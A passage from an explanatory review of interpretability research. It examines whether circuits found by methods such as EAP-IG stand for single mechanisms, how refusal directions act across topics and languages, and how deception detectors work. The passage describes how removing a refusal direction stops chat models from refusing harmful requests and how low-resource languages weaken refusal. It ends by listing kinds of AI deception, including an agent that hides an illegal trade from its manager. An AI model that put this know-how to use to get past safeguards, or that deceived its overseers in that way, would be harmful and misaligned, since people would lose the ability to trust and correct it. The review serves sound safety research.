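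Some structural differences do matter, and an intervention can show this. Sheng and Fu compared the circuits for proofs that combine two rules with the circuits for the separate rules, and found components that appeared only in the circuits for combined proofs. In one sparse model, removing these components reduced accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the separate rules stayed at 99.5% or higher. This selective damage showed that the extra components did something the simpler proofs didn't need.

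## Can one faithful circuit hide several mechanisms?

One mechanism can produce circuits that look different, so a researcher who compares lists of edges may count too many mechanisms. A researcher may also count too few, by finding one circuit with high faithfulness over the whole dataset and concluding that the model has one mechanism for the task when it handles different prompts in different ways. To test whether a faithfulness score would reveal this, Rai and colleagues built datasets that they knew contained two mechanisms.

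### One circuit for two unrelated tasks

They used four tasks:

- the John-and-Mary task
- addition, such as "10 + 50 ="
- sequence completion, where the model continues a repeating list of names
- entity binding, where the prompt puts, say, a medicine in box D and a rose in box C, and the model has to recall what is in box D

For each task, they ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts, kept the highest-scoring 5% of edges, and tested the circuit on 200 new prompts from that task and 200 from another. They then searched again on 600 prompts, half from one task and half from the other. These are the faithfulness scores for addition and entity binding in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters:

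| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half and half | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The single-task circuits are nearly useless on each other's prompts. The addition circuit does worse on entity binding than a model with everything ablated. But the circuit found on the mixture matches the addition circuit on addition and does at least as well as the binding circuit on binding (the difference of 0.10 is about the size of the noise). A reader who saw only the last row would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms.

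Comparing the circuits' edges does reveal the separate mechanisms. Of the edges in the mixed circuit, 28% also appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the binding circuit, and 2% in neither. So the search mostly combined parts of the two single-task circuits. All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed one contains only 43% of the addition circuit's edges. Yet it is just as faithful on addition, so more than half of the addition circuit's edges must be replaceable.

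This happens because EAP-IG scores every edge on every prompt and then averages:

s(e) = (1/n) · (s(e, x₁) + s(e, x₂) + … + s(e, xₙ))

Suppose one edge scores 0.4 on every addition prompt and 0 on every binding prompt, a second scores 0 and 0.6, and a third scores 0.02 on both. In an even mixture, their averages are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.02. The search ranks edges by their averages, so it selects the two specialised edges ahead of the one that contributes a little everywhere. An edge that scores 0.2 on every prompt would also average 0.2, so the ranking doesn't distinguish it from the first edge. A circuit with 5% of Llama's roughly one million edges has about 50,000, which is plenty to include both the addition edges and the binding edges.

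Averaging an edge's scores across prompts can hide a mechanism as well as merge it with another. If only 2% of the prompts depend on an edge, and it scores 0.4 on those, its average is 0.008, so it can rank below an edge that hardly matters on any prompt. If an edge supports the right answer on half the prompts and opposes it equally strongly on the other half, its average is 0.

A search can merge two mechanisms even when the prompts are unevenly mixed. In GPT-2 small, Rai and colleagues mixed the John-and-Mary task with sequence completion. When John-and-Mary prompts made up 30% of the data, the circuit was already 88% as faithful on them as a dedicated circuit, and at 40% it was just as faithful. Across ten combinations of tasks and models, no circuit from an even mixture scored below 0.46 on either task. Merging was less reliable with EAP, the cruder predecessor of EAP-IG. It didn't happen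 in two of nine combinations, and in one of these the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

A circuit found on pooled prompts may therefore pass a faithfulness test on every group in the pool even if the groups share no mechanism. To find out whether they share one, researchers need to extract a circuit from each group separately and test it on the others.

### Variants of the same task

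Prompts that everyone regards as one task might rely on different mechanisms, and researchers are more likely to pool such prompts by accident than to pool addition with entity binding. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of their four tasks, changing the complexity (three people instead of two, or eight boxes instead of two), the syntax (which box the question is about, or the order of the names) or the domain ("Person X" and "Person Y" instead of John and Mary). They compared only variants that differed in one of these respects, which gave 136 pairs across three models.

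For each pair, they found a circuit on each variant and tested it on the other. They counted a transfer as failed if the borrowed circuit's faithfulness score was lower than that of the variant's own circuit by more than a noise floor. To calculate a variant's floor, they drew two random samples, with replacement, from its 200 test prompts and measured how much its own circuit's faithfulness differed between them. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the differences. The median floor was 0.056, and the largest was 0.219. For each pair, they used the larger of the two variants' floors.

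| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Excluding it, 15 of 35 pairs transfer in both directions. The pairs also share circuits, so one unusual circuit can affect many of them.

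The largest losses occurred when the question was about a different box. Each prompt listed eight boxes, and the variants asked about the first box, the second box, and so on. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Box in question | That variant's own circuit | Circuit for the first box | Circuit for the last box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| 2nd | 1.11 | 0.89 | 1.06 |
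| 3rd | 1.08 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 4th | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 5th | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 6th | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 7th | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| 8th | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.93 |

On questions about the last box, the score drops from 0.93 with the circuit found on those questions to 0.27 with the circuit for the first box. Most of the decline comes at the end of the list, so distance alone doesn't explain it. Perhaps the model treats the most recently mentioned box differently. Earlier work cited by Rai and colleagues found three interacting mechanisms for entity binding where researchers had described a single circuit.

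### What one-way transfer can show

The circuit for the last box works on questions about the first box, but the first-box circuit doesn't work on questions about the last box. The first-box circuit therefore lacks something the model needs for the last box, but this doesn't show that the model uses two mechanisms. The last-box circuit may contain the whole first-box mechanism plus something extra, or the two circuits may be different mechanisms that share some parts. Rai and colleagues mention both possibilities and make their strongest claim only for pairs of circuits where neither works on the other's questions.

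One-way transfer can also result from an unlucky search. In Qwen, the circuit for prompts with three boxes scored only 0.41 on its own prompts. It failed on all six other list lengths, while the circuits for those lengths scored between 0.82 and 1.55 on the three-box prompts. Those six pairs count as one-way transfer, but they mainly reflect one poor circuit. The noise floor accounts for the choice of test prompts but not for the choice of prompts used to find the circuit, so it doesn't guard against this. A better baseline would be to extract two circuits from the same variant and measure how well each works on fresh prompts, as in Sun and Toneva's comparison of siblings.

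The test also penalizes a borrowed circuit only for scoring too low. A circuit that scores 1.55 passes, although it overstates the model's preference by about half. A circuit that scores 0.96 can fail if the variant's own circuit scores 1.08, even though 0.96 is closer to what the model does. The circuit for the last box failed this way on questions about the third box, and that pair is one of the seven where neither circuit transfers.

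The best evidence for separate mechanisms comes from the John-and-Mary task with letters instead of names. Person X and Person Y go to the store, and the prompt ends with "Person X gave a drink to Person". The circuits failed in both directions in all three models:

| Model | Letter prompts: own circuit | Letter prompts: name circuit | Name prompts: own circuit | Name prompts: letter circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
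| GPT-2 small | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

In GPT-2 small, Rai and colleagues also ablated every edge directly instead of estimating its effect from gradients. The circuits again transferred poorly in both directions. On letters, the name circuit scored 0.62 against the letter circuit's 0.90, and on names, the letter circuit scored 0.65 against the name circuit's 0.94. A likely reason is that the letter prompts end in "Person", which has already appeared three times, each time followed by a letter. Induction heads can use this pattern to promote X or Y, but the name prompts lack it. The borrowed circuits still recover more than half of the behaviour, so the two mechanisms probably have much in common.

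Edge overlap would have predicted these outcomes poorly. The median Jaccard overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transfer both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs where neither transfers. Two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant's prompts overlap by only 0.58.

### Grouping the prompts first

If averaging over different prompts is the problem, we can try to sort the prompts before averaging. Rai and colleagues call this data-driven circuit discovery. The search method itself doesn't change, and researchers could sort the prompts in many ways. The version they tested works as follows:

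1. Score every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress these marks to 20 numbers per prompt, and use a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar numbers.
4. Find one circuit for each group with EAP-IG.
5. Test every circuit on new prompts of all kinds.

The last step is essential because a clustering algorithm always returns clusters, even when the data has no real groups. As a control, they also split the prompts randomly into groups of the same sizes.

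The method worked well on mixtures of different tasks in all three models. In GPT-2 small, it divided a mixture of John-and-Mary and sequence prompts into seven groups, none of which contained both tasks. The circuits from the sequence groups scored near zero on almost all John-and-Mary prompts, and vice versa. Circuits from the random groups worked about equally well on both tasks, as we would expect from the mixing experiment.

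Within a single task, the results were weaker. For the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, the clusters separated the variants almost completely, but the resulting circuits showed a clear division in only four cases and a weak one in a fifth. Random groups showed a division in two cases. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also had to specify the number of variants. When the algorithm determined the number for tasks with two or three variants, it typically returned about ten groups.

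Clean clusters don't prove that the mechanisms differ. In Llama, the simplest sequence prompts formed their own cluster, even though their circuit and those of the harder sequence prompts all transferred to one another. The clusters may reflect surface features that change many small scores without changing the computation.

Grouping prompts also can't separate mechanisms that run at once on the same prompt. Rai and colleagues cite earlier findings that models recall facts by adding up contributions from several independent mechanisms, and do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics. If every prompt uses the same combination of mechanisms, all the prompts belong in one group, and that group's circuit will still contain every mechanism.

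### Circuits that every task needs

Two groups of prompts can depend on the same components simply because the model needs those components for almost everything. Successful transfer, which we have so far treated as evidence of a shared mechanism, can therefore have another explanation. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested this possibility in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that included addition, Boolean logic, the John-and-Mary task and science questions from school exams.

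They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task by taking the top 10% of components. A task's circuit, S, then consists of the components that appear in at least half of these prompt circuits, C₁ to Cₙ. They measured consistency as the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

reuse = average of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ| over all prompts

To measure specificity, they ablated circuits and recorded how much accuracy fell:

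gap for task A = drop on A without A's circuit − average drop on A without another task's circuit

A large gap means that a task depends especially on its own circuit. They did all this with whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and again with individual MLP neurons:

| | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Components, relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 |
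| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Relevance patching is a related method that passes gradients backwards through the model differently. With either method, component circuits are consistent but barely specific, and neuron circuits are the reverse. Li and Subramani found the same pattern when they ablated with averages instead of zeros.

The main reason seems to be MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appear in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them are MLP blocks. The other three are attention heads, one of which mostly attends to the start-of-text marker. The smaller Gemma 2 models are an extreme case. Each has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks, and a circuit has room for about 24 components. Well over 90% of the components in their circuits are MLP blocks, so any two circuits contain nearly the same ones, and ablating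 either circuit removes most of the model's MLP blocks.

A gap near zero doesn't prove that the circuits contain nothing specific, because two ablations that both destroy the model's ability to do anything will cause equal damage. Smaller ablations are more informative. When circuits contained only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models. Li and Subramani also compared pairs of circuits and ablated only the components that addition didn't share with the other task. This removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, ablating the unshared components hurt unrelated tasks at least about as much as the task itself.

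Suppose we ablate a circuit found on one wording of the John-and-Mary task, and accuracy on a second wording falls by 60 percentage points. If ablating the circuit for Boolean logic lowers that accuracy by 58 points, the 60-point drop is almost no evidence that the model uses the same mechanism to handle names in both wordings. Researchers who use ablation to test for transfer should report how much larger the drop is than the one caused by ablating circuits for unrelated tasks.

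Sufficiency tests are less vulnerable to this problem, because a circuit can reproduce a behaviour only if it contains everything the behaviour needs. General-purpose components won't be enough unless the test also supplies the ones specific to that behaviour. This may be why the addition circuit in the mixing experiment scored −0.17 on entity binding, even though the two circuits shared many edges.

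Neuron circuits are more specific, but they describe only a small part of what the model uses on any one prompt. Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2, which behaved much like neurons. On the John-and-Mary task, 256 features appeared in at least half of the prompt circuits. Ablating them left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own top features made the correct name at least 160,000 times less probable. The second ablation removed several times as many features, so the comparison is not entirely fair. Li and Subramani reasonably conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the right name vary between prompts. Keeping only what recurs can therefore discard the part that does the task, and averaging can merge parts of different mechanisms.

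The search method mattered even more than the task. Component circuits found for the same task by EAP-IG and relevance patching had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Li and Subramani didn't test models above 4 billion parameters or tasks that require several steps, so larger models might have circuits that are both consistent and specific.

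### Do the results conflict with phantom specialization?

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that different-looking circuits for rare and common words were largely interchangeable, whereas most of the pairs that Rai and colleagues tested failed to transfer in at least one direction. The studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the answer:

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Rai and colleagues |
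|---|---|---|
| What varied | How common the words are | Complexity, syntax or domain |
| How they selected edges | ACDC removes edges one at a time | EAP-IG ranks edges and keeps the best |
| Circuit size | Varies with the prompts | 5% of edges for every variant |
| Allowance for noise | Three extractions per condition | Resampled test prompts |
| What they measured | Share of right answers | Preference for the right answer over the wrong ones |
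| What counted as failure | Edges that help mainly their own condition, on average | A shortfall above the noise floor in a single pair |

The most important difference between the studies is probably how they changed the prompts. A copying rule is the same for rare and common words, but asking about the last of eight boxes instead of the first, or adding a third person, can change what information the model has to find and where. The studies agree where their tasks are most alike. Sequence completion also requires the model to copy from an earlier repetition, and all nine pairs of sequence variants transferred both ways.

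The conclusion also depends on what counts as failure. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for rarer words worked much better on common words than circuits for common words did on rarer ones. A pairwise rule might well count this as one-way transfer. Bayat Makou and colleagues instead averaged over all the conditions and attributed the asymmetry to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. Size can't explain any asymmetry among the variants, because their circuits are all the same size within each model.

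A fixed size creates a different problem, because 5% of the edges may be enough for one variant and too few for another. The ranking can also leave out edges that are useful only in combination. On the copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that EAP-IG circuits as small as those from ACDC recovered only 2% to 15% of the accuracy of their larger models, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC. EAP-IG did much better on the variants, with a median faithfulness of 0.90 on new prompts from each circuit's own variant, so missing edges could explain some of the failures but not all of them.

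The two studies' main conclusions are therefore compatible. Circuits with different edges may still implement the same mechanism, and a single faithful circuit may contain more than one. The studies disagree mostly about how to interpret one-way transfer, and neither provides enough evidence to settle that question in general.

Even when circuits fail in both directions, the searches may have missed a shared mechanism. Chen and colleagues found that a model can have many circuits for the same prompts. One of their circuits performs the John-and-Mary task with only three edges, and they could remove any of the three and still find another good circuit. EAP-IG may likewise have returned one circuit that suits names and another that suits letters, even though a third would suit both.

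Researchers could test this by searching on names and letters together for the smallest circuit that is faithful to both. If this circuit is hardly larger than the smallest one for names alone, the two kinds of prompt probably share a mechanism. If it is nearly as large as the two separate circuits combined, the search has probably joined two mechanisms, as it did with addition and entity binding.

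## Is refusal one mechanism across topics and languages?

People speak of "the refusal mechanism" largely because of *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found in each a single direction that controlled refusal. Removing this direction from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

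They estimated the direction as the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless instructions. The harmful instructions came from collections of requests that a safety-trained model should refuse, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. All the instructions were in English.

The evidence is causal, and it held in every model Arditi and colleagues tried. But a direction that controls refusal on these prompts need not be the only one, and they described their result as an existence proof. They also warned that "refusal direction" is only a label, since the direction might represent harm or danger.

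### Several directions on the same prompts

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for other directions that control refusal. They used gradient descent to find directions that make refusal more likely when added, and that affect only the answers to harmful requests when removed. They found whole cones of them. A cone is the set of all mixtures

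r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0

where the b's are directions at right angles to one another, and every mixture r has to control refusal. All the models they tested had cones of up to five dimensions, although some mixtures worked poorly in the larger cones.

Two directions at right angles can still depend on each other. Removing one leaves the other unchanged at that point in the network, but a later MLP block might write the second direction only if the first is present. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interference, so they defined a stricter standard, representational independence, under which removing either direction doesn't change how strongly the activations express the other at any layer. They found several directions that approximately met this standard and still affected refusal, though each new one worked less well than the last. In the smallest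 Gemma 2 model, the effects of these directions added up, as we would expect if each controlled something different.

This is weaker evidence for several mechanisms than it seems. Wollschläger and colleagues trained every direction to produce the same target responses, which they had generated with the original single direction, and they list this as a limitation. Because the search is unrestricted, it may also find directions that force a refusal in ways the model rarely uses by itself. The experiment shows how many directions can control refusal on one distribution of harmful requests, but it doesn't test whether the model refuses different kinds of request in different ways.

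### Judging harm and refusing

In the data that Arditi and colleagues used, the model refuses the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones, so a direction for "this is harmful" would fit the data as well as a direction for "I will refuse". Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that the two directions are distinct. Steering along the harmfulness direction can make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgement of harm. They also found cases where a model refuses an instruction it seems to judge harmless.

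In a later study, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues report figures that support this distinction. They estimated one direction by comparing harmful requests that the model refused with harmless ones that it answered. They estimated another by comparing harmless requests that it refused by mistake with harmless ones that it answered. A direction for refusal itself should appear in both, but the cosine similarity of the two directions was only about 0.10, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Repeated estimates of the second direction had a similarity of 0.77 with one another, so noise can't explain the gap. The usual "refusal direction" therefore seems to contain a good deal of information about harm, so it may not carry over to requests that a model declines for other reasons.

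### Eleven reasons to refuse

Joad and colleagues tested such requests directly. They sorted prompts from four benchmarks into 11 categories. Six concern safety or policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two concern things the model can't do. "Unsupported" requests need an ability it lacks, such as transcribing audio, and "humanizing" requests treat it as a person. Two more contain incomplete or unanswerable requests. The last comes from a benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

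For each category, they estimated a direction as Arditi and colleagues did, from 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model with 9 billion parameters, the similarity between two categories' directions ranged from −0.06 (incomplete requests and the dangerous-sounding benchmark) to 0.92 (hate speech and crime), and was typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions formed two groups, one for safety and policy and the other for inability and missing information.

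Joad and colleagues also estimated each direction repeatedly from separate samples of the same category. For most categories, these estimates had average similarities of 0.98 to 0.99. Many circuit comparisons lack this kind of baseline. It shows that the differences between categories aren't just sampling noise, but different directions could still have the same effect.

Joad and colleagues added each of the 11 directions to the activations while the model answered the same 200 prompts, 100 harmful and 100 harmless. They chose the prompts so that the model refused half of each group without steering. At the strength they used for their main results, whichever direction they added, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. They conclude that the 11 directions act as one shared control for refusal.

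At this strength, however, the model refuses nearly everything, so even directions with very different effects would look alike. Also, the direction for incomplete requests didn't work in Qwen-7B-Chat, where it left refusals at 50% and 47%, about where they started.

Weaker steering is more informative. These are the shares of harmless prompts that Gemma refused:

| Direction | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
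|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete requests | 20% | 38% | 47% | 88% |
| Humanizing requests | 24% | 38% | 66% | 97% |
| Help with crimes | 22% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Professional advice | 29% | 82% | 100% | 100% |

If we interpolate between the columns, the advice direction makes the model refuse half of the harmless prompts at a strength of about 18. The incomplete-request direction needs a strength of about 63, which is about 3.5 times as much. Joad and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the curves differ at moderate strengths and converge only at high ones. Comparing the rows is safer than fitting a curve from zero, because the figures at strength 10 are well below the 50% that the model is supposed to refuse without steering.

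Testing metric invariance requires trying the same direction on different sets of prompts, but here Joad and colleagues tried different directions on the same prompts. The table therefore shows that directions from different categories have different slopes, but not that any one direction's slope changes with the category of prompts it is tested on.

They did test one fixed direction across categories, by removing a direction derived from safety prompts. Of the prompts Gemma had previously refused, it still refused 34% to 45% in the four categories about inability or missing information, but at most 15% in the others. The safety direction therefore contributes to both kinds of refusal, which is evidence for a shared component and supports configural invariance. But refusal over inability or missing information seems to depend on something else as well.

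The results of removing the 11 category directions are harder to interpret. In Gemma, removing each direction affected between 0% and 14% of refusals across all categories, and Joad and colleagues say that the directions "transfer poorly". However, removing the directions for incomplete requests and for advice affected no refusals, even in their own categories, so these two results can't show whether the directions transfer.

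In the same study, directions built from a mixture of all the categories affected only 27% to 46% of refusals on average. The study reports this figure as 70% to 87%, depending on the model, and cites it as evidence of a shared core, but its appendix lists those numbers under directions built from other selections of prompts.

### Whether the model refuses, and how

The directions differ most clearly in the reasons the model gives for refusing. When asked how to steal money from an old woman, Gemma refuses whichever direction is added. Adding the direction for unsupported requests makes it answer that it has no body and can't steal anything, while adding a safety direction makes it answer that stealing is illegal and immoral.

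Joad and colleagues had a language model classify the reasons given on 25 harmful prompts for each direction. The table shows the most common type and its share:

| Direction added | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanizing | Inability (100%) | Safety (48%) | Safety (64%) |
| Incomplete | Unclear request (76%) | Unclear request (60%) | No refusal (60%) |
| Unanswerable | Inability (92%) | Safety (48%) | Inability (80%) |
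| Unsupported | Inability (100%) | Unclear request (40%) | Inability (84%) |
| Help with crimes | Safety (88%) | Safety (92%) | Safety (100%) |

The pattern is strong in Gemma and much weaker in Llama, where the humanizing direction produces more safety refusals than any other kind. So the claim that each direction has its own style may not generalise between models.

At high strength, the 11 directions have much the same effect on whether the model refuses but different effects on whether it gives a safety reason. Researchers would therefore report one mechanism if they measured only refusals or several if they measured only safety reasons, and either report would be accurate for the behavior measured.

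The reasons for refusal might just reflect the topics of the prompts. To check, Joad and colleagues rewrote the prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal, then estimated the directions again. Rewriting safety prompts as requests for something the model can't do raised the number of inability refusals from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three rewritings meant to invite safety refusals raised those from 26 to between 30 and 33, which could easily be chance, and the remaining two produced no shift towards the intended reason. This is good evidence that the reason for refusal can change while the topic stays the same in one case, but it doesn't show that this is generally true.

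Joad and colleagues attribute the shared effect to a core of common features. For each of 11 categories, they ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. About 880 to 890 of the top 1,000 features were on all 11 lists. The overlap is surprisingly large for directions that are often far apart. Only a few features are active at once, so lists this long may include many that don't distinguish the two kinds of prompt and are tied at zero. If the program breaks these ties by feature number, the same features will fill out every list, as happened with the attention heads that Sheng and Fu compared.

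### Changing the wording of a refusal

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, studied how steering changes the wording of refusals in Gemma-2-9B-IT. They compared harmful requests with self-reference questions, such as "What is your system prompt?", which the model also declines. They fitted a direction for each category to separate it from ordinary questions, and the two directions were about 75 degrees apart (a cosine similarity of 0.25).

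They then took the difference between the average activations on harmful requests and on ordinary questions, and added it while the model answered self-reference questions. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, so any change would be mainly in its wording. They also did the reverse, adding the self-reference direction on harmful requests. The table gives the number of matching expressions per 100 tokens:

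| Strength | Safety expressions on self-reference questions | Self-description expressions on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 3.95 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 7.11 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 9.50 | 1.91 |
| 2 | 10.37 | 2.75 |

Random directions of the same size produced 1.13 to 2.16 safety expressions and 0.22 self-description expressions. There were only ten prompts, but the increase doesn't come from one or two of them, since the median rose from 1.02 to 11.32. The main effect also appeared in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, where it peaked at 6.37, up from 1.72, then declined as the steering got stronger.

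Khindkar and Povarova put the asymmetry between the two directions at about tenfold, but in their own figures the first count rose by 7.8 and the second by 2.5, which is a threefold difference. Relative to where they started, the second rose more, by a factor of 13 compared with 4. The slopes also aren't directly comparable, because the counts come from different word lists, and the list for safety includes general refusal phrases such as "I cannot provide".

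The asymmetry also depends on which outcome is measured in another experiment, where they switched off sparse-autoencoder features associated with each direction. Switching off the harmful-content features reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left self-reference refusals at 100%. Switching off the self-reference features reduced self-reference refusals from 100% to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. The self-reference features therefore had the larger effect on refusals in their own category. But their effect was smaller when a language model rated how far the answers complied, because many outright refusals had become evasive replies.

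The two sets of features clearly have different functions, but the study doesn't test metric invariance because it measured each direction's effect on wording for only one kind of prompt.

### The same requests in other languages

Translating prompts is closer to the right design because it changes the language but keeps the request the same. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 other languages. Directions estimated from English, German, Chinese or Thai affected refusals in all the languages, and directions from different languages were roughly parallel. This is good evidence for configural invariance, since the same direction pushes the output the same way in each language.

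Refusal rates, however, varied widely by language. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed to refuse 1.9% of the harmful prompts in English, 3.5% in German, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. A model can therefore have a nearly universal refusal direction and still often fail to refuse harmful prompts in some languages.

Yoruba was the only language in the study with very few language technology resources. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in three more languages: Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia) and Tajik. The model failed to refuse 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

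With so few refusals in the last two languages, a direction can appear to work there when it does nothing. Ivanova therefore measured what share of the remaining refusals disappeared when she removed a direction. A value of 1 means all of them, 0 means no effect, and a negative value means that refusals increased:

| Direction from | English prompts | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
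| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably affect refusal in any language tested. That conclusion is too strong for the Tajik direction, which removed 63% of the Belarusian refusals. But neither direction works in its own language, while the English direction works in both Bashkir and Tajik.

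The most likely reason is that Bashkir and Tajik provide too few refusals for a good estimate of the refusal direction. The method keeps only harmful prompts that the model is inclined to refuse, and chooses among candidate directions by their effect on refusals. A poor estimate would fail everywhere, like the three-box circuit that failed on its own prompts, so its failure would tell us little about the mechanism. The refusal signal may also be in different layers in these languages. At the layer used for English, the Bashkir direction is almost perpendicular to the English one (cosine similarity −0.01), but the two align better in later layers. Tajik aligns best with English in earlier layers.

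### A different slope or a different starting point?

Ivanova also added the English direction at a single strength, and describes its effect in Bashkir and Tajik as only partial. Whether it is weaker there depends on how we measure it. In the last column, the log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of refusing divided by the probability of not refusing:

| Language | Refusals before | Refusals after | Rise in log-odds |
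|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 75% | 99% | 3.5 |
| Bashkir | 12% | 59% | 2.3 |
| Tajik | 8% | 57% | 2.7 |

In percentage points, the effect is twice as large in Bashkir and Tajik as in Belarusian, because refusal in Belarusian had little room to rise. In log-odds, the effect in Bashkir and Tajik is about two thirds to three quarters as large as in Belarusian. The Belarusian figure is imprecise because the 99% is rounded, so the rise in log-odds could be anywhere from 3.1 to 4.2. The slopes may well differ, but most of the gap between the languages' final refusal rates comes from their different starting rates.

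The different starting points don't establish a failure of scalar invariance, which concerns prompts with the same value of the internal variable. Nobody has shown that a prompt and its translation have the same value. The model may represent less harm in a Bashkir request, or it may represent the same amount and be less likely to refuse. The scores on the anxiety questionnaire were ambiguous in the same way.

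Wang and colleagues favour the first explanation, because the activations separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly in other languages than in English. But their measure of separation doesn't track refusal very well. In Llama, Yoruba scores 0.32 and German 0.22, although the model refuses far more often in German. Ivanova's scores fit better, falling from 0.36 in English to 0.17 in Belarusian and about 0.05 in Bashkir.

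A third possibility is that the model doesn't understand the request. Ivanova counts every response that isn't a refusal as compliance, so a confused or irrelevant answer in Bashkir would count too. She also relied on machine translation, which she checked using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and she was least confident about the Bashkir.

None of these studies carried out a full test of metric or scalar invariance:

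| Study | What varied | Strengths compared | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | The model | One | An effect on refusal |
| Wollschläger and colleagues | The direction | One | An effect on refusal |
| Joad and colleagues | The direction, on shared prompts | Several | Slopes for different directions |
| Khindkar and Povarova | The direction and the prompts together | Several | Slopes in different units |
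| Wang and colleagues | The language | One | An effect, and starting rates |
| Ivanova | The language | One | An effect adjusted for starting rates |

None of them carried a threshold for refusal over from English to another language. Researchers could run the metric and scalar tests fairly easily with the translated prompts, by plotting refusals against the value along the English direction for both versions of the same requests. If the two curves coincided, the lower refusal rate in Bashkir would have to come from a difference in the model's processing before that point. If they didn't, the same value would lead to different behaviour in the two languages, and a safety monitor with a threshold set in English would be unreliable in Bashkir.

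## Does a deception detector read the same thing in every kind of lie?

We can usually tell from a model's answer whether it refused. A lie is harder to recognise, because the same false sentence could also be a mistake or a line in a story that the user asked for. Researchers therefore try to detect deception from a model's activations. Ideally one detector would work on every lie, but "deception" covers behaviours that may have little in common inside the model:

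| Kind of deception | Example |
|---|---|
| Instructed lying | The system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) tells the model to give false answers |
| Role-play | The model plays a car dealer who hides a fault |
| Evasion | The model says it doesn't know something that it does know |
| Strategic deceit | An AI agent hides an illegal trade because it predicts that its manager would object |

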